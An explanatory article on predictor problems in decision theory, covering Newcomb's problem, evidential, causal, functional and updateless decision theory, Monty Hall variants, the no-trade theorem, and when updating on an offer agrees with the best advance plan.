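# Predictor problems in decision theory: what the offer of a choice tells you about the world

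## Predictors, offers and the theories of choice

Predictor problems are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In these problems, someone can predict your choice and has acted on the prediction before you choose. Philosophers have argued about them since 1969, mostly over whether you should value an act for what it causes or for what it indicates. In many newer problems, the predictor also decides whether you get a choice at all, so being offered one is evidence about the world.

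What an offer tells you about the world depends on the protocol, the rule that fixes when, to whom and on what terms someone makes the offer. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin where you cannot see it. If it lands heads, she goes home. If it lands tails, she knocks at your door and offers you a bet on how it fell. If you know this plan in advance, her knock raises your probability of tails from 1/2 to 1. Had she planned to knock either way, the same offer would leave it at 1/2.

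Conditional probability puts this into numbers. P(A | B), "the probability of A given B", equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is the share of B's probability in which A also holds. The stranger knocks only if the coin lands tails, so P(tails and offer) and P(offer) are both 1/2, and P(tails | offer) is 1. P(tails) is the prior probability, before you take the knock into account, and P(tails | offer) is the updated probability.

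### Omega and Newcomb's problem

The predictor in these stories is usually called Omega. On LessWrong, the online forum where much of the recent work began, Omega is an alien who puts humans into strange dilemmas. According to a half-joking list on the forum, Omega has made no known error in hundreds of experiments, has always told the truth about the set-up, deals with each person once, and uses neither time travel nor mind control.

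Each stipulation rules out a way of avoiding the problem. If Omega might lie, you would have to guess at its motives and at the protocol. If it predicted badly, you could hope it was wrong about you. Meeting it only once removes any reason to build a reputation, and the ban on time travel ensures that your act cannot cause the prediction. Omega's accuracy varies from story to story. Some writers make it perfect, but LessWrong warns that a perfect predictor can leave some "what if I did otherwise" questions without a defined answer, so a high figure short of 100% is often easier to work with.

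Nozick (1969) introduced the oldest of these problems to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Omega, the predictor, has already made its prediction and gone. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take that box alone, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Nozick asks only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the accuracy at 99%, which simplifies the arithmetic.

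Suppose you weigh each act by how things probably stand if you do it. If you take one box, the chance that Omega foresaw it and filled the box is 99%, so the act is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If you take both, the box is full only when Omega erred:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first sum as $999,000 at one point, but give $990,000 when they repeat the calculation for their own theory.) With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough.

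The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If p is your probability that it is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. David Lewis (1981) writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that if he had taken only one box, he would have been a thousand dollars poorer than he will be after taking both.

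One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question in Lewis's title, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", because one-boxers tend to leave with the million and two-boxers with the thousand. Two-boxers answer that Omega has chosen to reward an irrational disposition and, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* presents their side, that this is no reason to leave money behind once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Nozick had already noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly on what it is. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

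### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each camp has a general theory behind it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your doing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot cause. Lewis credited his version of CDT to Gibbard and Harper (1978). Their paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, starts from what would happen if you performed each act.

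The cleanest way to see the difference is to split the state of the world in two, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, do. Let K stand for the factors that your act A cannot influence, such as what Omega predicted yesterday. Let C stand for the factors it can influence, and u for utility. Then the value of A is:

EDT: Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

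CDT: Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

Reading each line from the right, you first average the utility over the consequences C that might follow in a given K, then average the results over the possible Ks. The two lines differ only in whether the first probability, the weight on K, may depend on the act you are considering. In Newcomb's problem, K is the content of the opaque box. An EDT agent gives "full" a weight of 0.99 when she evaluates taking one box and 0.01 when she evaluates taking both. A CDT agent gives "full" the same weight, p, for both acts.

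Newcomb's problem leaves out one thing that every problem about offers needs, namely something you observe before you choose. Both theories handle it by ordinary updating. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two values, for an observation x, as

EDT: E[u | A, x]

CDT: E[u | do(A), x]

where E is the expected value. The operator do(A), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets your act to A and recalculates only what lies causally downstream of it. In the notation with K, the weights become P(K | x, A) for EDT and P(K | x) for CDT.

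### Functional and updateless decision theory

Two younger theories move the point at which you intervene. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Write F(x) for what your procedure returns on observation x. You then pick the act a that maximises

FDT: E[u | do(F(x) = a)]

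Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and the predictor to two working calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's display, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same. So in Newcomb's problem the prediction changes with F, and FDT yields the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT keeps the form of the CDT formula and changes only what counts as K, because the prediction depends on your decision procedure even though your act can't affect it.

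FDT still differs from EDT in which correlations it counts. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) object that EDT counts every correlation between an act and the world, including those that arise without any dependence on the agent's decision. FDT counts only those that run through the agent's decision procedure. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one has a general method for working out such dependence from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

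Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and grew out of discussions on LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the start of the forum to February 2009 and Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a problem about a request for money after a coin toss, to 19 March. On 13 August came Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name. Under UDT you carry out the response that belongs to the best plan, where a plan (or policy) is a rule saying how you respond to each thing you might observe, and you rank plans without first updating on what you did observe. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formulas. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a plan π is

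UDT: Σ_h M(π, h) × u(h)

where h runs over possible histories of the world and M(π, h) is the probability of history h if your procedure carries out π. You find the plan π* with the highest total, and on observing x you do π*(x). That total is the plan's advance value. It includes the histories in which Omega never comes to your door.

A UDT agent still responds to evidence, because its plan can prescribe different responses to different observations. In Dai's example, the agent draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white, and is scored on its prediction of each colour. The best plan is to give the share of red among the balls still left, which is the same figure that a person who updated after every draw would give.

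The four theories disagree when both boxes are transparent. Omega now fills the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box upon seeing it full. (This condition matters because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, if Omega had to predict your act outright, someone who took one box only when it was empty would make every prediction false.) If you see the million, then under EDT and CDT you condition on what you see and compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, so you take both boxes. Under FDT you ask what follows if your procedure, shown a full box, returns "one box". Omega has then probably foreseen it and filled the box. Assuming you would take the thousand if you found the box empty, the expected value is $990,010, against $11,000 if the procedure returns "both". UDT gives the same answer by comparing plans. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the common view favours taking both here,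 which is understandable, since the FDT agent gives up $1,000 that she can see because the other box might have been empty, even though she can see that it is full.

FDT and UDT agree in that case, but they are not quite the same theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, FDT picks one act for the current observation and holds the procedure's other outputs fixed at what you believe they are. Dai's first version of UDT worked in a similar way, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with this. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for $10 or $20. She gets nothing if a simulation of her, shown the other result, asks for a different sum. If she chooses each response separately, she may settle on $10 because she expects the simulation to ask for $10, whereas she always gets $20 if she chooses the whole plan at once. Dai revised UDT to choose whole plans,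 and McAllister's formula for plans is the revised version.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT that ranks whole plans. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) still objects to FDT as published, arguing that in games where a player and her exact clone receive different roles, it updates on the role, while UDT does not. A correction to the post says that the objection may not apply to the version that ranks whole plans.

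### Three probabilities

For any state of the world that matters to your choice, then, there are three figures to keep apart:

- P(state), the prior probability;
- P(state | offer), the updated probability;
- P(state | offer, act), the probability once you also take into account what you do.

When neither your act nor your procedure can influence a state, such as the result of a coin toss, an EDT agent weighs acts by the third figure and a CDT agent by the second. A UDT agent uses the first figure to weigh whole plans, and an FDT agent uses it to weigh her procedure's outputs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) concludes that when you can infer from Omega's visit how a coin fell, that knowledge doesn't change what you should do under UDT.

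In the standard Newcomb problem the first two figures are equal, because everyone tacitly assumes that Omega would have set out the boxes whatever it predicted. In their diagram of the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares mark the place for an observation as unused. The assumption is optional. If Omega invites only people whom it expects to take both boxes, an invitation means that the opaque box is empty, and all four theories favour taking both. Many later predictor problems drop the assumption, and all three figures can then differ.

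A new protocol again uses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega offers everyone a bet, but if it lands heads, Omega offers the bet only to people it correctly predicts will accept. Suppose there are 400 people, half of them accepters, and the coin lands heads for half of each group. Omega makes the offer to all 200 people with tails and to the 100 accepters with heads, so 100 of the 300 offers are on heads. P(heads) is therefore 1/2, but P(heads | offer) is 1/3 for someone who does not yet know which group she belongs to. All 200 accepters get the offer and half of them have heads, so P(heads | offer, accept) is 1/2. P(heads | offer, refuse) is 0, because refusers get the offer only on tails.

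Now suppose the bet pays $12 on heads and costs $10 on tails. With the third figure, accepting is worth $1 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so an EDT agent accepts. UDT and FDT agents also accept, because a UDT agent assigns the same $1 to the plan of accepting and an FDT agent assigns it to the output "accept". A CDT agent who thinks she is equally likely to be an accepter or a refuser uses the 1/3, expects to lose $2.67, and refuses. But her figure depends on how likely she thinks she is to be an accepter, and if she is more than 5/6 sure that she is one, she accepts too.

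## How an offer changes the probabilities

When the protocol depends on the state of the world but not on how you would respond, Bayes' rule is all you need to find the updated probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds. For two possible states, S₁ and S₂,

P(S₁ | offer) / P(S₂ | offer) = [P(S₁) / P(S₂)] × [P(offer | S₁) / P(offer | S₂)].

To update on an offer, you multiply the prior odds by the ratio of two likelihoods. The likelihood P(offer | S₁) is the probability that you would get the offer if S₁ were the true state, and you need to know the protocol to calculate it.

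Suppose the stranger with the coin always asks, in the same words, whether you'd like to bet on how it fell. If she always knocks when it lands tails but only one time in four when it lands heads, her offer makes the odds of tails to heads 4 to 1, so P(tails | offer) is 4/5. If she always knocks on heads but only one time in four on tails, P(tails | offer) is 1/5.

An offer can be rare without being evidence about how the coin landed, because only the ratio of its probability on heads to its probability on tails matters. Suppose the predictor visits one house in a million and picks it without regard to the coin. Her visit to you was equally improbable on heads and on tails, so the odds are still even.

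### Monty Hall

The standard demonstration is the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let you switch to door 2. When Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her magazine column in 1990 that they should switch, thousands wrote in, including some professional mathematicians who told her she was utterly wrong.

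Suppose a contestant in the Monty Hall problem picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Rosenthal (2005), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, calculates how likely the host was to open door 3 for each possible location of the car. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the others and picks door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he never opens that door. The likelihoods are therefore 1/2, 1 and 0. Since the doors started out equally likely, the updated probabilities keep the same ratio, which makes them 1/3, 2/3 and 0. Switching wins two times in three, although most people give each of the two remaining doors a chance of 1/2.

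Rosenthal then changes one detail. The host slips on a banana peel and falls against door 3, which swings open and happens to show a goat. The accident was as likely to reveal a goat with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, so each of those doors now has a probability of 1/2. You see the same goat behind the same door, and switching gains you nothing. (Even this example has its critics. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues that the banana-peel story as Rosenthal words it is equivalent to the original problem, and constructs another version in which the chances really are equal.)

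The table gives the probability that the host opens door 3, shows a goat and offers the switch, under four protocols.

| What the host does | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat, choosing at random if he has two | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat, and opens door 2 if he can | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
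| Opens a door and offers the switch only if you picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Your door's chance doesn't necessarily stay at 1/3 just because the host could always show you a goat. People often reason as if it did, which gives the right answer in the top row. But in the third row the host can also always show you a goat, and your chance falls to 0. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found versions of this reasoning in many reputable sources, and they recommend asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

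They also list what vos Savant's wording leaves open, including whether the host had to offer the switch. They think readers usually fill such gaps as the puzzle's author intended. According to *Appendix D*, a teaching text on the controversy, Monty Hall told the New York Times in 1991 that vos Savant was right, but only for a host who must always open a door and offer a switch. Suppose the host always shows a goat, but offers the switch with probability a if you picked the car and b if you didn't. Once he offers it, the odds that you have the car are a to 2b, so you should switch only if b is more than half of a.

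### When the content of a message is enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when you can ignore the protocol and simply rule out whatever a message excludes. They distinguish a "naive" space, which lists only the states of the world, from a "sophisticated" one, which lists each state together with what you might be told in it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, and conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer only if you are equally likely to receive the message in every state it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random.

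The host who knows where the car is can't satisfy this condition. When he opens door 3, he tells you that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. If it is behind door 2, he is certain to open door 3, so the condition requires him to be certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 1 as well. But then he never opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1, so a contestant who sees door 2 open can be sure that the car is behind door 3. However he chooses which door to open when the car is behind door 1, the condition fails for at least one of the two doors.

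Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition typically fails. If there are two possible messages, it can hold for both only if the states compatible with both have a total probability of 0 or 1. They also prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only when no state is compatible with more than one message. You can't tell whether the condition holds from how often each message occurs, because any set of message frequencies is compatible with it, though sometimes only if you give zero probability to states you had thought possible.

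The condition always holds when someone chooses what to look at without regard to the state of the world and then reports what is there. The host who opens door 2 or door 3 at random does this, so the simple reasoning that fails for the usual puzzle correctly gives 1/2 in his case.

An offer rarely rules out any state, so conditioning on its content alone usually leaves your prior probabilities unchanged. Keeping them is correct only if the offer was equally likely in every state. Conditioning on the content is also safe with the stranger who knocks only on tails, but for a different reason. In any given state, she either always knocks or never does.

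Glenn Shafer, a statistician, argued in 1985 that you may update on news only if a protocol specified in advance that you might learn it. In *Comment* (2021), he explains the argument with a tree. Suppose you will learn the answers to three yes-or-no questions in order. The 8 possible sequences of answers form 256 sets, each of which is an event with a probability. But the tree has only 7 points at which you still have something to learn. At each point you condition on the answers so far, so you never condition on most of the 256 events.

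Bayesians usually reply that you should condition on everything you have learned, including the fact that you learned it. Shafer answers that this already requires a protocol, because your model must then specify what you would learn in each state. He calls it deceptive to leave that requirement unstated. He thinks stating it makes it obvious that people often can't meet it.

The three prisoners problem is a close relative of Monty Hall. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The guard knows who it is but may not tell Art his own fate, so Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will be released. The guard names Carl. If Art just rules Carl out, his own risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would have risen the same way if the guard had named Bob. Let q be the probability that the guard names Carl if Art is to be executed.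 Art's risk after hearing "Carl" is then q/(1 + q), which is 1/3 if q is 1/2 but can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Shafer concludes in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that if Art has no idea how the guard chooses, Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument.

In the same article, Shafer softens the demand for a protocol, allowing you to update without one if the choice of information isn't systematically biased. But he admits that he can't define "biased" precisely without specifying a mechanism, which would bring the protocol back. He also warns that people who condition on whatever information they get may be open to manipulation by those who supply it. This is an obvious worry when an offer comes from someone who stands to gain from it.

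### A bet on an election

The LessWrong post *Bets and updating* describes such an offer. There is an election tomorrow, and you give each of two candidates a 50% chance. A man offers you a bet in which he pays you $20 if the first candidate wins and you pay him $10 if the second does. At 50%, the bet is worth $5 to you on average. According to the post, whether you should take it depends on how you interpret his decision to offer it.

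A simple protocol makes this exact. With probability k the man already knows the result, and he then offers the bet only if you will lose. Otherwise he knows nothing and always offers it. If you are going to win, you get the offer only when he is ignorant, so

P(offer | you win) = 1 − k and P(offer | you lose) = 1.

Since the prior odds are even, the updated odds of winning are 1 − k to 1, and

P(you win | offer) = (1 − k) / (2 − k).

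The expected gain from accepting is $20 times the probability of winning minus $10 times the probability of losing, 1/(2 − k). That comes to $(10 − 20k)/(2 − k).

| k | P(you win given offer) | Expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 1/4 | 43% | $2.86 |
| 1/2 | 33% | $0 |
| 3/4 | 20% | −$4.00 |
| 1 | 0% | −$10.00 |

The bet stops being favourable at k = 1/2. By the same calculation, a bet in which you win W dollars or lose L is favourable when (1 − k)W is greater than L, so an even-money bet is bad at any k above zero.

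The offer also makes it less likely that the man knows the result, because an informed man would have offered the bet only half the time. The probability that he knows falls from k to k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 if k is 1/2. Your chance of winning is still lower than it was before he made the offer, because if he knows the result, you lose.

In practice, k will depend on the stake. According to *Bets and updating*, you can probably assume that someone who offers you a large bet knows a fair amount about the outcome, so you should move your estimate towards the odds on offer. But if you do the same for a five-cent bet, anyone can mislead you for almost nothing. A commenter adds that bookmakers face this problem daily. They limit the stakes of well-informed bettors and use those bettors' choices to correct their odds.

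This is a problem for measuring a person's beliefs by the bets she will accept. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed such a method in 1926, noted that offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. He compared it to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which disturbs the field. In the election case with k = 1/2, someone whose prior probability is 50% won't accept anything worse than 2-to-1 odds, so an observer who took her betting odds for her prior opinion would record 33%.

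### The no-trade theorem

How high should k be? If the man is as careful as you are and wants only to make money, a well-known result in economics suggests that it should be very high. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information alone gives rational traders no reason to trade. They assume that:

- no trader likes risk for its own sake;
- before the private information arrives, the traders have used up every trade that would benefit one of them without harming another (economists call this a Pareto-optimal starting point);
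- the traders agree on how probable each piece of information is in each state, though they may disagree about how probable the states are;
- it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing, so each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions, every trader must be indifferent between trading and not trading, and if they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all. Nobody starts with a reason to trade for insurance, so the only motive left is the hope of an advantageous bet. At least one trader can then infer from the others' willingness to trade that his side of the bet is bad.

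Milgrom and Stokey show the reasoning at work in a bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. If the state is A, Ben pays Ann $1, and if it is B, she pays him $1. Neither can see the state, but both know how it goes together with a number x:

| x | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann learns only whether x is in {1, 2}, in {3, 4} or equal to 5. Ben learns only whether x is equal to 1, in {2, 3} or in {4, 5}. Suppose x is 3. Ann learns that x is in {3, 4} and gives her side a chance of 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Ben learns that x is in {2, 3} and also gives his side a chance of 2/3. If they reason no further, both accept.

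Now suppose each considers when the other would accept. If x is 1, Ben knows it and refuses, because state A is then four times as likely as B. So if Ann sees {1, 2} and Ben is willing, x must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She also refuses when x is 5. Therefore, if Ben sees {4, 5} and Ann is willing, x must be 4, which is bad for him, so he refuses too. If Ann sees {3, 4}, she can then work out that Ben will accept only if x is 3, where the two states are equally likely. This lowers her chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2, so she refuses if she is even slightly risk-averse. Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

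If the man offering the election bet is ignorant and shares your 50%, he gives away $5 on average, which no careful and selfish person would do. So if you were sure that he was careful and selfish, and that he would share your 50% if he were ignorant, you would set k at 1. You can hope to gain from the bet only if one of these assumptions is false. He may be careless, enjoy gambling, or want insurance against a result that would hurt him. He may also think the second candidate is likelier to win, and never have had the chance to bet with you before.

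### Omega and Omicron

*Bets and updating* then describes a harder case, in which two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, are excellent at predicting your reactions as well as the election. This Omega mainly wants your money, so it looks for bets that you will accept and lose, and offers you the best of them. Omicron mainly wants you to be wrong about the election, so it looks for bets that you will refuse but that will push your beliefs the wrong way. One of them offers you a bet, but you don't know which one.

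If you are the kind of person who accepts, the offer probably came from Omega, and accepting will be very expensive. If you refuse but move your estimate sharply towards the odds on offer, it probably came from Omicron, and your estimate is now less accurate. So you should neither accept nor update. According to the post, you then don't want to take a bet that you believe is probably extremely good.

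One reply to the post is that this never happens if the predictors are good enough. They foresee that you will neither pay nor change your mind, so neither predictor has a reason to approach you. That protects you, but it doesn't settle what you should believe if an offer does come. With perfect predictors and this disposition, P(offer) is zero in every state, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

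If the predictors sometimes err, the question has an answer again. Suppose the bet pays you if the first candidate wins, and you were equally likely to be Omega's target or Omicron's. Omega makes this offer only if the first candidate will lose and it wrongly expects you to accept, an error with probability e. Omicron makes it only if the first candidate will win and it wrongly expects you to change your mind, an error with probability f. The updated odds that the first candidate wins are then f to e. If both err equally often, your 50% estimate was right. The bet is then favourable, but you get such harmless offers only because you are not the kind of person who accepts them.

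Another commenter doubts that such predictors are possible. If you decide by simulating Omega and Omicron while they simulate you, they seem to need a solution to the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop. No program can determine this for all programs. The reply is that Omega and Omicron need to predict only you, not every possible program, and that the halting problem is solvable for real computers because they are finite.

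### When you do not know the protocol

The problems so far have specified the protocol, or at least the probabilities of a few protocols. Alicorn's 2009 LessWrong post *Bead Jar Guesses* leaves it out. Omega shows you an opaque jar of solid-coloured beads and asks for your probability that the bead it is about to draw will be red. Alicorn suggests about 0.083, reasoning that red is one of twelve basic colour words in English.

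The commenters argued about whether the question is itself evidence. One held that with no information the answer should be 0.5. Alicorn objected that you would then have to say 0.5 for blue and for yellow too, and that someone could sell you a set of bets that you were sure to lose money on overall. The commenter replied that each new question would change the earlier answers. Questions about several basic colours would make it more likely that the jar holds beads in those colours, and a question about dark turquoise would suggest a much longer list of colours. Alicorn thought such information was negligible, because you know even less about why Omega asks than about what is in the jar.

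Another commenter then asked whether Omega had chosen its question in a way that was uncorrelated with the bead's actual colour. Alicorn said yes, apart from the fact that red is a colour. The question is then equally likely whatever the bead's colour, so it is no longer evidence for red over any other colour. A further commenter complained, fairly, that the post should have included this important information.

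Without that stipulation, some readers would refuse to give a number. One commenter wrote that if you have no information, the only correct answer is that you don't have a probability. This is close to Shafer's view of Art and the guard, and for a thought experiment it is often the sensible response, since the author can be asked to finish the story. (People have the same kind of dispute about Omega's rule in a later puzzle about an unreliable calculator.)

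The alternative is to treat the protocol as one more thing you are uncertain about. One of Alicorn's commenters proposed this for the beads: start with a prior over the mechanisms that might have filled the jar, and update it as beads come out. The same can be done for the ways Omega might choose its question. If your probabilities for the protocols don't depend on the state, the likelihood you need is the average

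P(offer | S) = Σ_i P(protocol i) × P(offer | S, protocol i).

Suppose all the beads in the jar are the same colour, with twelve colours equally likely. With probability r, Omega asks about the beads' actual colour, and otherwise it picks one of the twelve colours at random. After Omega asks about red, the probability that the beads are red is r + (1 − r)/12. If r is only 10%, the probability is 17.5%, more than double Alicorn's figure.

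The correct method is to average the likelihoods of the offer, not the final chances of winning. In the election bet with k = 1/2, the chance of winning is 0 if the man knows the result and 1/2 if he doesn't. The overall chance is 1/3, not the simple average of 1/4, because a man who doesn't know the result makes the offer twice as often as one who does.

Critics of averaging can fairly ask where the probabilities of the protocols come from, since a prior over Omega's motives may be no better founded than a guess about the beads. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes other updating rules for such cases, in which the simple method fails and the correct one is hard to apply. Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the missing probability. Suppose the host in Monty Hall always shows a goat and offers the switch, and opens door 3 with probability p when he has a choice. Rosenthal finds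 that once the host has opened door 3, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + p). This is never below 1/2, so you can safely switch without knowing p.

In the election bet, by contrast, the right choice changes at k = 1/2. You have to give the man an answer even if you decline to state a probability. If you care only about expected money and you turn him down, you are behaving as if k were at least 1/2.

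## When updating on the offer agrees with the best advance plan

You can decide about the election bet after the man makes his offer, by updating on it, or you can settle the day before how you would answer. If you plan to accept, you win $20 with probability (1 − k)/2 and lose $10 with probability 1/2, so the plan's advance value is $(5 − 10k). This is positive when k is below 1/2, which is also when accepting looks good after the offer.

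In most ordinary bets, updating on the offer and following the best advance plan lead to the same choice, so people rarely ask which to use. With a predictor, the two methods can give different answers.

### A bet on a signal

Suppose a fair coin lands out of your sight, and a device signals "heads" or "tails". The signal is right 80% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. After seeing the signal, you may bet on heads, which wins $10 if the coin landed heads and loses $20 if it landed tails.

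If you update first, a heads signal raises your probability of heads to 0.8, and betting is worth

0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $4.

After a tails signal, it is worth

0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $20 = −$14.

So you bet after a heads signal and decline after a tails signal.

If you plan first, you have four plans to compare. The table shows what each one pays for every combination of coin and signal, with the prior probability of the combination in brackets.

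| Plan | Coin heads, signal heads (0.4) | Coin heads, signal tails (0.1) | Coin tails, signal heads (0.1) | Coin tails, signal tails (0.4) | Advance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | $10 | $10 | −$20 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Bet only after a heads signal | $10 | $0 | −$20 | $0 | $2 |
| Bet only after a tails signal | $0 | $10 | $0 | −$20 | −$7 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best plan is to bet only after a heads signal. Betting is worth $4 once you have seen that signal, and the signal is heads half the time, so the plan is worth $2 in advance.

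An offer can also serve as the signal. If a stranger watches the device and offers you the bet only when it signals heads, getting no offer replaces the tails signal. Accepting is still worth $4 once she has made the offer and $2 in advance.

### The general condition

Let s be the state of the world and x everything you have observed when you choose, with "no offer" counted as one possible observation. A plan π prescribes the act π(x) after observation x. In general, its advance value is

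V(π) = Σ_s Σ_x P(s) × P(x | s, π) × u(s, x, π).

The plan appears twice on the right, because a predictor who knows your plan could change both what you observe and what you are paid. Now suppose three things hold:

1. In every state, the chance of each observation is the same whatever you plan to do, so P(x | s, π) is just P(x | s).
2. What you get after one observation doesn't depend on what you would have done after another, so u(s, x, π) is just u(s, x, π(x)).
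3. Each observation occurs at most once in any world, and to only one decider.

The third condition lets you treat P(x | s) as the share of worlds in which you make this choice, and count the payoff of each world once. By Bayes' rule, P(s) × P(x | s) equals P(x) × P(s | x), so you can regroup the sum by observation:

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) × [Σ_s P(s | x) × u(s, x, π(x))].

The part in square brackets is the expected utility you would calculate after observing x and updating. Its weight, P(x), is the same for every plan, and each act π(x) appears in only one term, so you can maximize each term separately. You therefore get the best plan by choosing, for each observation, the act that looks best after updating on it.

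Conversely, a best advance plan prescribes an act that is best after updating on any observation with positive probability. If it prescribed an inferior act, replacing that act would raise the plan's advance value. The plan can prescribe any act after an observation with zero probability, because that choice doesn't affect the advance value.

Economists call a closely related property dynamic consistency. Galanis (2021) describes it as the requirement that a plan optimal in advance remains optimal in every later period, however information arrives. He pairs it with consequentialism, which requires that your preferences after an observation ignore forgone payoffs and events that didn't happen. Ordinary expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both, but only because no one in the standard model reacts to your plan.

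A predictor can break the first condition by making an offer only to people it expects to respond in a certain way. It can break the second by paying you after heads for what you would have done after tails. It can break the third by putting the same question to more people, or more copies of you, in one state than in another. The two methods can still agree when a condition fails, since one act may be so much better than the others that it comes out best under both.

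Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses a similar distinction to define which problems are a fair test of a theory. A problem is fair to a theory that updates if your payoff depends only on how you behave given the inputs you actually receive, while for an updateless theory the payoff may also depend on how you would behave given other inputs. Someone who updates can therefore dismiss a problem as unfair if its payoff depends on what she would do given other inputs, though she will still get less money from it.

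### When you guard against the worst case

The derivation also assumes that you have a single prior. The previous section ended with people who refuse to give a probability for the protocol. They could instead use the minimax rule, which is to choose the act with the best worst-case expected result over a set of probability distributions. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that under this rule, updating and planning can disagree even when nobody is predicting you.

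In an example from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way that keeps its overall chance of heads at 1/2. You see the first toss and can then bet on the second, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. In advance, the plan of always accepting has an expected value of $1 even in the worst case. But once you have seen the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case you are sure to lose $10, so you refuse, whichever way the first toss fell.

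Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution. The advance plan is right if he has to pick before the first toss is known, but you should refuse if he can wait until afterwards. They prove that the conflict disappears if every observation is possible and the set of distributions is "rectangular", which roughly means that any of its probabilities for the observations can be combined with any of its conditional probabilities after each one. With a single distribution there is never a conflict, because the bookie has nothing to choose. This is a fairly strong reason to assign probabilities to the protocol, even rough ones.

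### Why Newcomb's problem is a different dispute

The standard Newcomb problem satisfies all three conditions. You see the same two boxes whatever Omega predicted, and you see them once, so the sum over observations has a single term with weight 1. Updating on the offer therefore changes nothing, but EDT and CDT still disagree.

The derivation took P(s), here the probability that the opaque box is full, to be the same for every plan, but an EDT agent lets it depend on her act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat a problem as Newcomblike when the act changes the probability of something it doesn't cause.

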